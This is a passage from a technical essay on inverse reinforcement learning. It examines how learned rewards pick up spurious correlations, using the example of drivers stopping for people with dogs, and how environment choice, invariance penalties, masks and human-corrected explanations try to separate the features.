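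In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned rewards rely on irrelevant features. A robot arm hands over a coffee mug while following a person's wishes, such as keeping it away from a laptop. The reward network receives 19 numbers about the arm, the objects and the person, most of which don't matter for any one wish. In tests on a real arm, the researchers added random noise to the irrelevant numbers. The reward from an existing IRL method changed considerably more than that of a version trained to ignore them, and led to worse choices of path. So IRL can give weight to details that the demonstrator doesn't care about, but here too the correlations were accidental and their strength is unknown.

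A maze experiment in *TW-CRL* (2025) comes closer to a planted correlation. In every demonstration the goal was in the same grid cell, so "reach the goal" and "reach this cell" fitted the demonstrations equally well. Policies were then trained and tested with the goal either in that cell or anywhere in the maze. GAIL's average return was 159 in the first case and 55 in the second. The paper's own method fell only from 253 to 221, and one weak method rose from 51 to 68, though its results varied widely between runs. Varying the goal's position also makes the maze harder to learn, even with a correct reward. Without results for policies trained on the true reward under the same conditions, it is unclear how much of GAIL's drop came from rewarding the cell instead of the goal.

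## Would demonstrations from several environments separate the features?

If the demonstrators in that last maze had also shown the task with the goal in another cell, they would have taken different routes, and a learner could have distinguished "reach the goal" from "reach this cell". A second environment can separate people from dogs in the same way, but only if it contains the right situations.

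### Environments as experiments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. They define an environment as everything about a task except the reward, so an experimenter can move the walls of a maze without changing the agent's reward function.

Rescaling or shifting a reward creates a harmless ambiguity called representational unidentifiability, a term that also covers the all-zero reward. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards both explain the behaviour observed so far but would produce different behaviour in some other environment. Demonstrations from more environments can remove only the experimental kind, which includes the confusion between people and dogs.

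In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new behaviour shows that it also values y. In another maze, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives an idea of how large y's reward is.

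Amin and Singh first give the learner complete control over where each action leads, and let it see the agent's choice in every state. The learner then does the following:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
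3. Adjust α, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. This α locates the state's reward on the scale from best to worst.

Each environment can test many states at once. With 1,000 states, the learner needs about 27 environments to estimate every reward to within 1% of the range. It uses ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

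For the drivers in the running example, the worst outcome is driving past a person and a dog together, and the best is a clear road. Drivers with weights (4, 4) would find driving past a lone dog as bad as a gamble with α = 0.5. For drivers with weights (8, 0), α would be 0, because to them passing a lone dog is no worse than a clear road. These gambles would immediately distinguish the two sets of weights, but nobody could offer them in real traffic, and Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic.

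They therefore also study a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. Its greedy rule picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards, however the agent behaves there. To rule out nearly as much as the best possible strategy, this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules.

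With either strategy, the learner can learn only from the environments on the list. If owners leash their dogs on every street on the list, the learner learns nothing about lone dogs, even with the best strategy.

### When two environments determine the reward

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to separate the features if the demonstrator is noisily rational and the learner knows how often the demonstrator takes each action in every state. A single environment leaves one unknown per state, such as whether the car's reward is for braking or for standing still. A second environment can settle this if braking has different consequences there.

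Formally, two rewards that both explain the behaviour in the first environment differ by

v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′)

for some function v, where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. To explain the behaviour in the second environment too, they must also differ by an expression of this form with that environment's γ and T, though v may be another function. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if only constant functions make this possible. Demonstrations from both then determine the reward up to an added constant.

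*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test a computer can run. The test arranges the transition probabilities of both environments in one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With n states, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

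Suppose a car is either moving or stopped and can either brake or drive on. Braking always stops a moving car on a dry road, but only half the time on ice. With two states the required rank is 3, and the dry and icy roads together reach it. Two dry roads have a rank of only 2, so the learner still can't distinguish a reward for braking from a reward for standing still. Replacing the icy road with one where braking fails once in a hundred tries would also give a rank of 3, but the equations would be nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated behaviour could produce large errors in the reward.

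Whether a dog is in the road usually doesn't depend on what the driver does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if a state includes such an outside variable, no number of environments determines the reward completely. Adding any amount to the reward for every moment with a dog in view, whatever the car does, would leave the drivers' behaviour unchanged, because they can neither cause nor avoid such moments. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the car can't choose its route. The amount would matter if the car could take a short cut past a dog park, because its choice of route would then affect how often a dog was in view.

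Most uses don't require the complete reward. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for generalising from two environments to a third. If demonstrations from the third would not narrow down the reward further, every reward that fits the first two leads to optimal behaviour in the third. They tested this in a grid where wind from four directions, which the agent does not control, pushes it around. Four experts, each with a different mix of winds, provided enough information to train an optimal policy for other mixes, although the reward remained undetermined. By analogy, a reward learned from sites that differ only in how often dogs appear might generalise to other such sites.

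All these conditions assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's behaviour in every state. If the states include lone dogs, the learner already knows whether drivers stop for them, without needing a second environment. If no recording contains a lone dog, the learner has to leave those states out. A dry city and an icy one could then determine the reward in every remaining state, but people and dogs always appear together in these, so the penalty could still belong to either. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Rolland and colleagues require that no feature be a weighted sum of the others, which rules out a person feature and a dog feature that always agree.

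### What a site can't reveal about the weights

Larian and colleagues study the weights directly. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, applies when the differences between journeys in a second environment cover a direction in weight space that no combination of differences from the first environment covers. Some reward then fits all the feedback the first environment could provide but contradicts feedback from the second.

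The table applies this to the choice between driving on and stopping. Each row gives the totals for driving on minus those for stopping.

| Situation | People passed | Dogs passed | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Person with dog | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Person alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A site with only empty roads and pairs covers two of the three directions, because no combination of those rows gives one more person and one dog fewer. The proof moves the true weights along the missing direction, from (4, 4) to (4 + t, 4 − t), which leaves the reward for pairs unchanged. At a site with lone dogs, the car still stops if t is less than 3 but drives on if t is greater. So the theorem guarantees that some reward that fits the first site fails at the second, but not that every wrong reward does. A learner that inferred (6, 2) would have the drivers' weights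 wrong but still stop for lone dogs.

A site that is missing a direction is inadequate, but covering every direction isn't always enough if the learner sees only demonstrations. For example, if people also cross alone, the site covers all three directions, but the stops of a perfectly reliable driver still fit any dog weight of −3 or more.

Larian and colleagues show the effect of layout with two small grids of white and grey cells, which have the same rewards but differ in arrangement and end point. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but some that fit in the second don't fit in the first. A reward learned in the first grid therefore works in both, while one learned in the second can fail in the first. More demonstrations in the second grid wouldn't help, because this comparison already uses all the optimal ones. The researchers also sampled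 200 layouts of six cells. The range of possible weights was narrow for some layouts and much wider for others, typically those with more grey cells.

### Choosing sites by what they add

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), is for a teacher who can use many environments but give only a little feedback:

1. List every distinct constraint on the weights that feedback in any of the training environments could produce.
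2. Choose the environment that supplies the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the list.
3. Within those environments, choose individual pieces of feedback in the same way. These can be demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops.
4. Infer the weights from the chosen feedback with Abbeel and Ng's method.

Suppose drivers in a business district meet empty roads, litter, and people with dogs. Drivers in a suburb meet only empty roads and people with dogs, and drivers in a village meet empty roads and lone dogs. HSCOT starts with the district, which offers the most kinds of choice. The suburb then adds nothing, so HSCOT skips it and goes to the village. But HSCOT counts constraints without weighing their importance. If several other sites each added two new kinds of litter, HSCOT would choose them before the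 village, and a teacher who ran out of time might never reach it.

The researchers tested HSCOT on two families of 50 simulated environments, one of plain 6 × 6 grids and one of grids with lava. They held out 10 environments of each family and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, gave the same amount of feedback, drawn at random from all the training environments. On the held-out environments, HSCOT's rewards led to zero regret in the plain grids with every kind of feedback, and close to zero in the lava grids. Uniform teaching left clear regret in both families.

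With demonstrations in the lava grids, HSCOT used an average of 5.5 environments, compared with 7.1 for the uniform teacher, so its advantage did not come from using more environments. But HSCOT also chose the feedback within each environment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of environments. Emergency stops were less reliable than the main result suggests. In a separate map of 50 lava grids, they left a mean regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds of feedback left no regret.

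HSCOT covered all the constraints on its list, but the list contains only what the training environments can supply. If every training site has leashed dogs, HSCOT can reach 100% coverage without including a lone dog. The held-out sites may not reveal this gap, because they come from the same distribution as the training sites. If 2% of all sites have loose dogs, there is an 82% chance that none of ten held-out sites will have them. If a company then expands into a region where loose dogs are common, its new sites will come from a different distribution.

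The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the car's software reports a person with a dog as one object and has no category for dogs, no choice of site will let the learner separate the effects of people and dogs on the reward. With an extra feature for "human and dog together", as in the DogWalk simulation, separating the three weights requires demonstrations with people alone, dogs alone and pairs.

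The least realistic assumption is that the teacher knows the true weights, since anyone who could write them down might program them into the car. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) instead let the learner choose environments based on its current beliefs about the reward. For each environment, the learner computes the policy with the lowest expected regret, averaged over the rewards that remain possible. It then requests demonstrations in environments where that policy still has high regret.

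Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to (4, 4) and (8, 0). Stopping for pairs is right under both, so a site with leashed dogs has an expected regret of zero. For a lone dog, stopping is the safer choice, but there is an even chance that it wastes 1 unit, so the expected regret is 0.5. The learner would therefore select the site with lone dogs for further demonstrations. It can do this without knowing the true weights, but only if it assigns some probability to weights under which dogs matter. If it assigned all its probability to (8, 0), it would calculate zero expected regret at both sites.

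Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with adversarial IRL on four simulated control tasks. The table gives the scores in new test environments.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Random environments | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Varying the environment helped in most cases. Only in the maze was choosing environments by regret clearly better than choosing them at random, since the margins of error overlap in the other three tasks. In Swimmer, plain behaviour cloning scored 130, more than any IRL method.

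A newer method by Villin and colleagues first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then selects the dynamics that should most reduce uncertainty about it. The method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

### Ten sites with leashed dogs or one with loose dogs

Suppose an engineer can record drivers either in ten cities where dogs are always on a leash or in one town where they often run loose. If people and dogs always appear together in the ten cities, recording all ten fills the same two rows of the table as recording one. The town adds the row for a dog alone. If one in 20 encounters there involves a lone dog, 80 encounters will include about four. If drivers stopped for all four, that would be strong evidence that they care about dogs.

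The learner may still learn about ice, narrow streets or cyclists from the ten cities. But the number of sites is a poor measure of how well a dataset separates two features. A better measure is the number of recordings that contain each feature without the other, or that show a driver making an effort to avoid such a situation.

Recordings from the town help only if its drivers want the same thing as drivers elsewhere. Dogs run loose there every day, so the town's drivers may have learned that the dogs get out of the way, and may not stop for them. A reward learned from the pooled town and city recordings would then give dogs less weight than city drivers do. Recording some of the city drivers in the town would avoid this problem.

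Differences in skill are easier to handle. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* turns a stated level of imperfection for each demonstrator into a constraint on the reward and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarges it. One of the paper's guarantees requires good coverage of the task but doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator. This suggests that a mediocre driver who meets lone dogs can be more useful than an excellent driver who never does.

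### What it costs to record a lone dog

If no suitable town is available, the engineer can stage the scene on a closed track with a dummy dog or build it in a driving simulator. Either is safer than letting a dog loose in traffic, and the engineer can repeat the scene as often as needed. But drivers who know that the dog isn't real may drive on because nothing can get hurt, or stop because they think the engineer wants them to. Either reaction would enter the training data as if it were a reaction to a real dog. As a partial check, the engineer could also stage a person with a dog and see whether drivers treat the staged pair as they treat real pairs.

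Whether staging scenes is worth the effort depends on where the car will drive. With the frequencies used earlier, ignoring lone dogs for a million scenes is as bad as making 300 unnecessary stops if the car drives at site A, or 150,000 if it drives at site B. The same few staged scenes would prevent the loss at either site.

The engineer also has to decide which features to separate. With 20 yes-or-no features and a reward that adds up their weights, 20 kinds of scene, each with one feature alone, would be enough to tell the weights apart. If any two features can also have a joint weight, as in DogWalk, covering the pairs takes another 190 kinds of scene. Covering every possible combination would take about a million. Features that can't occur separately anywhere, such as a dog and its tail, don't need to be separated, because confusing them never changes what the car does. For other features,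 someone has to suspect that a particular pair matters before anyone will stage scenes to separate it.

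## Can a training method favour the feature that stays predictive?

Invariance methods require less foresight than staging scenes, because the engineer doesn't have to identify the misleading feature in advance. The engineer keeps the demonstrations in groups, for example one per site or driver, and the training method favours features whose link to good behaviour is the same in every group. This works only if the misleading feature's link to good behaviour differs between the groups.

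### From grouped recordings to a penalty

Suppose 200 scenes are recorded at each of two sites, one by a park and one by a station. Half the scenes contain a person and the rest show an empty road. Dogs appear only with people, accompanying 90% of them by the park and 60% by the station. The drivers care only about people, so they stop for every person and never on an empty road. The car's camera detects every dog but only 70% of the people. Whenever it reports a dog or a person, the drivers stop. The table shows, for each cue, how many times the drivers stopped when the camera did not report it.

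| Missing cue | Park | Station | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog in view | 10 of 110 (9%) | 40 of 140 (29%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| No person recognised | 30 of 130 (23%) | 30 of 130 (23%) | 60 of 260 (23%) |

A learner that pools the sites and relies on one cue will choose the dog cue because it leaves 50 stops unexplained, while the person cue leaves 60. It would miss most people at a site with few dogs. Relying on both cues leaves only 15 stops unexplained, but they make up 3% of the remaining scenes by the park and 11% by the station. Only the figures for the person cue are the same at both sites.

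Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for ordinary prediction tasks, turns this comparison into a training objective. The model has two parts: Φ turns the raw input into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the model's average error in group e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best choice for Φ in every single group.

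The dog cue violates this condition. In scenes without a dog, the best w for the park would predict a stop 9% of the time and the best w for the station 29% of the time, so no single w is best at both.

The exact problem is hard to solve. The usual approximation, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²],

where the gradient ∇w is the slope of the group's error at w = 1. If the slope is zero, a slight rescaling of the predictions would not reduce the error in that group. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

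Ovinnikov and colleagues carry this over to maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the noisily rational model to whole journeys. A neural network computes features φ(ξ) of a journey ξ, and the journey has probability

p(ξ) = exp(ψ·φ(ξ)) / Z,

where ψ holds the weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The error is the average of log Z − ψ·φ(ξ) over the demonstrations. As ψ changes, ψ·φ(ξ) changes at the rate φ(ξ), and log Z changes at a rate equal to the average of φ over the journeys the model predicts. The slope is therefore the gap between two averages, and the penalty for group e is

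‖(average of φ in the group's demonstrations) − (average of φ under the model)‖².

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL closes the same gap, but only for the pooled data. Let the feature be "stopped with no dog in view". The pooled fit predicts such a stop in 20% of dogless scenes, or 22 stops by the park and 28 by the station. The drivers made 10 and 40. The two gaps of 12 stops cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training leaves the fit unchanged. Squaring the gap separately for each group prevents this cancellation. If each such stop counts as 1, the gap is 0.06 per scene and the penalty is 0.0036 at each site. The penalty for the person cue is zero at both sites, so a large enough λ makes the learner switch to that cue, with a slightly worse fit. If λ is too large, the learner may be left with features that are stable but useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory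 of deep learning, lists this failure among the hazards of such methods.

### When the share is the same at both sites

Now suppose that dogs accompany every person at both sites. The drivers stop in all 100 scenes with a dog and in none of the others. The penalty for the dog cue is then zero at each site, however large λ is. The dog cue also predicts every stop, while the person cue still misses 30 per site, so the learner will choose the dog cue.

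The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If dogs accompany 90% of the people at both sites, the drivers at each site stop in 10 of 110 dogless scenes, and the penalty is again zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a spurious feature "can also look invariant" if the environments do not vary the right factors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, therefore builds its training sets so that the strength of the misleading correlation differs between them. An engineer with existing recordings can compare the shares across sites before training, but only for features that someone has thought to measure.

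The penalty can also remove a feature that matters. Drivers who care about dogs as well as people would produce the same recordings, so the penalty would still favour the person cue and push the weight on dogs towards zero. The car would then ignore a lone dog. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) says IRM is meant to discard every environment-specific correlation as spurious. This aim is too broad for rewards, because a correlation may differ between sites and still reflect something the drivers want.

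### Tests on learned rewards

Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that experts in all groups share at least part of their reward and differ because of personal preferences. They first tested the penalty in a small grid where an agent must travel from the bottom left to the top right. Three groups of experts took different routes, supplying 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the paper's text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to the figure caption. The largest group therefore supplied either 78% or 93% of the data.

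Without the invariance penalty, the learned reward overfitted the demonstrated routes, and a standard penalty on large weights did not fix this. With the invariance penalty, the reward took the different routes into account, and raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 improved it further. The evidence is pictures of the learned rewards. The paper suggests that the better reward would be easier to use on a grid with added obstacles, but doesn't test this.

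A larger test used five simulated walking robots. For each robot, the researchers learned a reward from ten expert runs, altered the physics, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table gives the true reward these policies earned after random changes to the robots' body mass, with the spread across runs. Adversarial IRL is the base method. The smoothness penalty is a common alternative that discourages abrupt changes in the learned reward and does not use groups.

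| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2D | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty raised the average for all five robots. But for Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty achieved most or all of the same gain without information about groups. The invariance penalty's clearest advantage over the smoothness penalty was for Humanoid.

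The researchers also chose the penalty strengths separately for each robot, from four values for invariance and two for smoothness, and reported the ones that performed best. Someone without the true reward could not choose them this way. Ovinnikov and colleagues name tuning λ as the main obstacle to applying the method.

In these experiments, the researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to an expert policy's actions and did not plant a misleading feature, so the results mostly concern robustness to new physics. An earlier navigation task by Ovinnikov and Buhmann, in which each expert passed through a different intermediate point, is closer to the problem of correlated features, but its results are mixed. With one update of GAIL's classifier per round, the penalty raised the policy's score from −26,703 to between −25,703 and −22,836, depending on λ. With two updates per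 round, it lowered the score from −22,320 to −27,169 or worse.

### Too few sites

The park and the station differ in only one misleading feature. Suppose that everyone without a dog is pushing a pram, and that these people make up 10% of those by the park and 40% of those by the station. The feature "dog or pram" then covers every person at both sites, so it explains every stop and has a penalty of zero, even though the shares of dogs and prams differ greatly between the sites. A car that relies on this feature will fail wherever people walk alone. Recordings from a third site with such people would expose the error.

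Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers. In their model, some features have the same relation to the right answer at every site, while for others the relation varies. If the learner observes a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more sites than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best stable one. With twenty varying features, IRM would need at least 21 sites, even with unlimited data from each.

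The problem is worse when features are mixed non-linearly. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come close to minimising the penalised objective, and almost match the best stable predictor on the training sites, yet do no better than ordinary training on sites that differ enough. If the misleading correlations are reversed at those sites, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, so training may not find it. The proof is also about classifiers, but many learned rewards are neural networks too, and Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty relies on the linear form of IRM.

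Small groups are also a problem. Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM can generalise worse than ordinary training, and call it "extremely fragile to sampling". With 16 scenes each from the park and the station, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.06 for the person cue, as large as the real gap for the dog. In the gridworld, the smallest group had only one or three trajectories from which to estimate its average.

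Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) partly defend IRM in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, finding that how it compares with ordinary training depends on how the data arose. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) agrees that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance, and tries to repair it by extrapolating the penalty across data distributions, as if the training environments were more varied. The repair worked in small simulations and with large networks. But extrapolation can only enlarge differences that already exist, and there are none if dogs accompany everyone at every site.

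### Separating what the sites share

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, added the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation methods. In their control tasks, it generally brought no improvement and made training less stable. Their own method, invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL), learns a policy, not a reward. It assumes that each observation combines a shared part, which determines the expert's actions, with a part specific to the site, and that the recordings omit nothing that affects those actions. It also needs at least two training sites that differ in the site-specific part. ICIL then works as follows:

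1. Train a classifier to guess the site from the shared part, and adjust the shared part until the classifier can't.
2. Make the two parts jointly predict the next observation, while keeping them independent of each other.
3. Train the policy on the shared part alone, and discourage it from straying into situations unlike those the expert visited.

In one experiment, the demonstrations were doctors' decisions to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. The researchers added variables that agreed with the decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training groups, but 80% of the time in the test group. Predicting the opposite of such a variable would be right 90% and 80% of the time in the training groups, but 20% of the time in the test group. ICIL matched the doctors in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 79.4% for the best existing method. Behaviour cloning scored 78.3% on its own and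 79.1% with the IRMv1 penalty.

ICIL requires the shared part to have the same distribution at every site, which is a strong assumption. If people cross the road more often by the station than by the park, the presence of a person helps identify the site. Step 1 then pushes the method to discard the feature that the drivers care about.

*Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need group labels. It makes small changes to the site-specific part of an observation, choosing those that most alter the learned shared part, and penalises the alteration. In control tasks with deliberately added misleading features, it outperformed methods that had the labels. It still assumes that the features behind the expert's actions work the same way everywhere.

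### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Many IRL methods raise the reward along the demonstrated paths and lower it elsewhere, so it gives little guidance in new places. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, replace this criterion with two alternating steps:

1. Improve a policy slightly under the current reward.
2. Compare the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, and change the reward so that step 1 would have brought them closer.

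Because the policy explores as it learns, the reward has to be useful in states no demonstrator visited. The method needs no groups, but it needs an environment to explore and a training algorithm that lets it calculate how changing the reward would change the policy.

In a simulated reaching task, BC-IRL had a success rate of 100% on goals from the demonstrated region, and adversarial IRL had 96%. The researchers then drew goals from a region almost three times as wide and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. These policies succeeded 76% of the time with BC-IRL's reward, with a spread of 16 points, and 34% of the time with adversarial IRL's. Behaviour cloning succeeded 35% of the time.

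The tests changed starting points and goals but did not separate correlated features. If people and dogs always appear together in the recordings, a reward for stopping only for dogs produces a policy that matches every recording, so step 2 has nothing to correct.

### Masks over the state

A mask limits which parts of the state a policy can use. Some methods derive masks from language instructions, but *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) learns one from demonstrations alone. It multiplies the state s by a matrix M and gives the policy only the result, Ms. The weights in each row of M add up to 1, so more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Ordinary imitation training sets the weights. The method assumes that each number in the state describes something relevant or something irrelevant, but not both.

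In simulation, a robot arm moved a target block among distractor blocks whose positions varied at random, and the mask largely suppressed the irrelevant objects. When the researchers changed the table and the lighting, every method's performance fell by at least 45%. TransMASK still did better than most alternatives, although some had trained on both scenes. TransMASK's advantage in unfamiliar scenes is 30% or more according to the paper's abstract, but about 9% according to the introduction.

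Parekh and colleagues warn that in small datasets, accidental correlations can make the mask keep irrelevant features. More data won't help if the misleading feature is the cleaner signal. When a feature and a noisy copy of it compete for weight, the original has the advantage, which is usually the right outcome. By the park, however, the camera misses 30% of people, while only 10% of people there lack a dog, so a mask trained there could keep the dog and drop the person.

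## What can people tell the learner that demonstrations do not?

A mask trained only on demonstrations can keep the dog feature and drop the person feature, an error any of the drivers could correct in a sentence. Larian and colleagues showed that when people and dogs always appear together, no number of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops can separate the two. The learner needs another kind of input, such as a comment on the reward itself or a scene that someone has changed.

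### Correcting an explanation of the reward

Mahmud and colleagues let a tester inspect the learned reward, in a method they call REVEALE. It starts from ranked journeys and a set of test situations taken from the recordings, then works as follows:

1. Work out how probable each reward function is given the rankings, and take the most probable one.
2. For each test situation, show the tester the reward and a score for each feature's contribution to it.
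3. If the tester approves, store the explanation as correct. If not, the tester either writes down the right scores or compares the explanation with one from another probable reward function and picks the better of the two.
4. Rule out the reward functions whose explanations conflict with these answers, and repeat from step 1 until the tester approves every explanation.

Suppose the learner has learned weights of 8 for people and 0 for dogs. One standard way to explain a reward is to give its slope with respect to each feature, which for a weighted sum is the feature's weight. When the tester asks about a person with a dog, the explanation shows a score of 0 for the dog. The tester can find that odd without having thought of a dog on its own.

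The tester then sees the explanation for (4, 4) and prefers it. If the method compares explanations by their direction, as Mahmud and colleagues do for weighted sums, this answer rules out every reward closer in direction to (8, 0) than to (4, 4). Among weights that add up to 8, this leaves only those that give dogs at least 2.3. The penalty for stopping is 1, so the car will now stop for a lone dog. The method needs another answer to rule out (0, 8), under which the car would drive past a lone person.

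A tester who can state the exact slopes removes all the ambiguity in one answer, but that means writing down the weights, which Abbeel and Ng could not confidently do for driving. Ranking two explanations is easier. Each ranking of two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven would remove about 99% of it. Mahmud and colleagues caution that real explanations may not be random in the way their proof requires. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off at 64 explanation rankings for weighted-sum rewards and 256 for neural networks, compared with 128 and 1,024 when they added ranked journeys instead.

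Besides slopes, they tested two other kinds of explanation: saliency maps, which give only the size of each slope, and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to situations similar to the one being explained. The table gives the average reward that policies earned in test environments after the tester had ranked explanations. In LavaLand, the training data contain no lava. In CoinRush, coins and enemies have fixed colours in training but can have different ones in the test.

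| Domain | Ranked journeys only | Slopes | Saliency maps | LIME | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Slopes brought the learned reward close to the best possible in four of the five domains. In DogWalk, saliency maps led to much worse results than no explanations, because they don't show whether a feature counts for or against an action. If the true weights for stopping were 4 for people and 2 for dogs, a dog weight of −2 would produce the same map, even though it would make a dog a reason to drive on. Either dog weight would also explain why a reliable driver stops for a person with a dog.

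Averages can also hide failures. Even with slopes, the DogWalk policy ran into a person or a dog about 11% of the time. Mahmud and colleagues report no experiments with human testers, and their analysis assumes that every ranking is correct.

An explanation of a single situation can mislead when the reward isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a neural network has learned a penalty of 8·h·d for driving on, which is zero unless a person and a dog are both in the road. When both are there, the slope is 8 for each, so they get equal credit in the explanation, as they do with the weights (4, 4). The two rewards have different slopes on an empty road, where the network's are zero. To catch the error, the tester would have to ask about an empty road and know what the slopes should be there.

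The tester also has to understand the features. *Tell me why* (2024), which presents another way of learning from explained preferences, names this as a limit of REVEALE. If a network takes in raw camera images, its inputs are pixels, so the tester has no "dog" input to score.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose a misleading signal that the user doesn't already know about. They planted such signals in training data so they would know which models relied on them. Their results make them doubt that feature attribution, the kind of explanation REVEALE uses, helps practitioners much with this task. They found that it can point to a misleading signal even in a model that doesn't use it. A DogWalk tester has an easier job because there are only five named features to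 check.

### Teaching features and editing scenes

People can also teach a robot one feature at a time. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues describe this method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), which extends their 2021 work. To teach a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems comfortable. The researchers call this movement a feature trace.

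The person doesn't have to give a feature value for any position. The learner assumes that the feature weakens along the trace, so a trace of 20 positions supplies 190 ordered pairs. By default, it also assumes that every trace starts where the feature is strongest, here directly above the laptop. A neural network learns the feature from the traces, and the robot then infers the feature's weight from ordinary demonstrations or corrections. Rewards that people taught from scratch this way usually performed better than rewards that a network learned directly from the raw state. The advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

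Feature traces don't determine the reward weights. Even if a car has learned to recognise dogs, recordings of people with dogs don't show how much weight it should give them. A trace can also be ambiguous, because if a cup stands beside the laptop, the robot's hand moves away from both.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested this arrangement. Their method, FERRET, accepts ordinary traces but adds a kind in which the system replays the robot's motion while the person moves an object, until the motion is acceptable. The robot's speed, posture and path stay the same, so the motion can only have become acceptable because the object moved.

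The original feature-trace method was compared with two new designs, a relational model and a graph model. The relational model receives each object's type, attributes and position relative to the robot's hand, and scores each object separately. Moving the laptop left therefore changes the laptop's entry in the same way as moving the hand right. The graph model, which has two variants, learns the relations between objects itself.

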